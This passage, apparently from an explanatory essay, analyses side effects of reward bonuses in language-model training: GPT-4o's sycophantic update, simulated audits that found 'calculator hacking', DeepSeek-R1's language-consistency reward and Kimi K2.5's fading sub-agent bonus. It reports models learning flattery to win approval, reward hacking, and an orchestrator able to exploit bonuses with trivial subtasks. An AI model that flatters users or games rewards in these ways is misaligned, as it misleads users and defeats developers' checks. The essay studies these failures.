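A developer who uses simulation to check for side effects of a tool reward needs the simulated tools to behave as they do in real use. Simulation was better at discovering calculator hacking than at predicting its rate. In a retrospective test, an automated audit of simulated conversations would have found the behaviour before GPT-5.1 was released. This is one success with a fairly common behaviour, and Williams and colleagues call it limited evidence. The audit also looked for misaligned behaviour, so it might have missed a harmless habit such as mentioning goblins.

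OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) uses the same method and reports that some rates of misalignment were higher than GPT-5.4's and some were lower. It warns that the estimates probably contain meaningful bias.

### An added signal in GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had meant the update to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

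In May OpenAI reported that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Adding rewards together can produce this result. Suppose the main reward lowers the score of a flattering answer by 0.3, and two new signals each raise it by 0.2. With either new signal alone, the net effect is still a loss of 0.1, so testing each change separately would find no problem. With both, the net effect is a gain of 0.1, and training starts to favour flattery. OpenAI did not publish the real weights, so these numbers are only an illustration. Because rewards can combine in this way, a developer needs to test a new bonus alongside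 all the other rewards the model will train on.

The checks before release were also poorly suited to finding the problem. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, testers were told to focus on tone and style, and their instructions did not explicitly mention sycophancy. Some thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI launched it after users in a trial rated it well. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* also criticised the company for ignoring its expert testers.

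The trial was limited as a safeguard because its measure of success was so close to the training reward that it could share the reward's errors. If users like flattery, they will give it a thumbs-up in training and good ratings in a trial. There is no independent measure of good tone, and the expert testers' doubts were the closest thing to one.

The update resembles a blanket bonus, because users can rate answers to almost any question. OpenAI rewarded approval, and the model apparently learned flattery as one way to get it. This differs from a bonus for searching, because OpenAI never chose flattery as a target.

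### Working backwards from the behaviour

In all three cases, developers noticed something odd in a model and then looked for a cause. A model trains on many rewards and datasets, so a search for one that favours a given word will probably turn up some candidates by chance. OpenAI's explanation of the goblins has stronger support than a chance match, because the suspect reward favoured creatures in most datasets and belonged to the personality where most of the creatures appeared. A bug that rewarded web use is also a plausible cause of pointless web use, although outsiders cannot inspect the bug. The explanation for GPT-4o is the weakest of the three, because several changes were made together and OpenAI called its view of their combined effect an early assessment.

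OpenAI has not reported a training run that left out only the suspected reward for any of these cases. Comparing one release with the next is a poor substitute, since the whole training recipe may change. Williams and colleagues also found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week within one model's lifetime than between releases. OpenAI also edits system prompts and makes other adjustments while a model is in use.

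The main strengths of these reports are their realism and scale. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations. A benchmark of 500 questions would miss a behaviour as rare as calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 about 84% of the time, even if the questions resembled real use. Laboratory experiments also rarely continue through several generations of a model, so they could easily miss a behaviour that returns through reused training data.

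The published cases cannot show how often bonuses go wrong. Many people had noticed the flattery and the goblins before OpenAI explained them, and a developer has less reason to publish a side effect that nobody outside has seen. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary system for disclosing such problems, with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. This should make the record more complete, but OpenAI still decides what to investigate and publish. All three cases come from OpenAI, perhaps more because it is willing to describe them than because its models are more likely to misbehave.

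### A language reward with a known cost

Developers also report shaping terms that they added on purpose and kept. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning but tended to mix languages, for example switching between English and Chinese partway through a solution. The reward for a correct answer did not discourage this. DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language.

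DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the target language, to the reward for accuracy. On a question where switching languages would leave 80% of the words in the target language, staying in that language throughout earns an extra 0.2. The policy therefore gains from consistency unless it lowers the chance of a correct answer by more than 20 percentage points. In a comparison on a 7-billion-parameter model, consistency declined during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. The actual loss in accuracy was much smaller than 20 points, with mathematics scores about the same and coding scores slightly lower.

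DeepSeek accepted the loss because people find reasoning in one language easier to read. The task reward had left out something the developer wanted, as a robot's reward can leave out posture, so a bonus that preserved the best policy would not have helped. DeepSeek trained the same model with and without the language reward, which makes its report better evidence of cause than the accounts of GPT-4o or the goblins. However, the comparison used a small model, so the loss could differ in the full-sized one.

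### A bonus that fades to zero

The Chinese company Moonshot used a temporary bonus to train Kimi K2.5, a model that can divide a task among copies of itself. A main agent, the orchestrator, creates sub-agents and gives each one part of the work. According to the technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the orchestrator tended to fall back on doing everything itself, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. Similarly, models stopped using visual tools in experiments that rewarded only correct answers.

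Moonshot kept the sub-agents fixed and trained the orchestrator with the reward

$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

Here $r_{\text{perf}}$ is the task reward, $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards starting sub-agents, and $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards sub-agents completing their assigned work. Moonshot included $r_{\text{finish}}$ because an orchestrator can collect $r_{\text{parallel}}$ by starting many sub-agents without dividing the task usefully. The orchestrator can still exploit the two bonuses together, since trivial subtasks are easy to finish. Moonshot therefore reduced the bonus weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero over the course of training, leaving only the task reward at the end.

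Another part of the design encourages the orchestrator to divide work well even after the bonus is gone. Moonshot limited the number of steps in each attempt, but at each stage it counted only the orchestrator's steps and those of the slowest sub-agent. If the orchestrator takes 2 steps and three sub-agents take 10, 12 and 20, the stage counts as 22 steps instead of 44. If one sub-agent does all the work while the others sit idle, the stage still counts as 44. Dividing the work well therefore lets the model do more within the limit.

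On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Kimi K2.5 scored 78.4% with sub-agents and 60.6% without them. The difference measures how much sub-agents helped during the test. Finding out how much the bonus helped would require training another orchestrator without the bonus.

How quickly a bonus fades can affect whether a model keeps using sub-agents. Suppose using them at first lowers accuracy by 8 percentage points, and practice closes this gap steadily over 300 updates. A bonus that starts at 0.1 and falls steadily to zero over the same period stays above the gap until both reach zero, so training favours sub-agents throughout. If the bonus instead falls to zero over 200 updates, it drops below the gap after about 86, when sub-agents still lower accuracy by almost 6 points. Training then discourages their use, and the model may stop using them before it has learned to use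 them well.

Group normalisation can also interfere with fading out a bonus. It cancels out the bonus's size in groups where every answer is correct, so reducing the bonus changes little there until it reaches zero, when its effect stops suddenly.

Su and colleagues reduced the bonus for visual operations as the model used them more. The bonus returns if use drops again, which protects against a second collapse. But it can also keep use near the target on questions where the operations achieve nothing. A fixed schedule like Moonshot's eventually removes that incentive, but it may remove the bonus too early.

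Neither method necessarily removes a habit that the model has already learned from the bonus. If the developer reuses the model's answers, a harmless habit that remains can enter the next model's training data.
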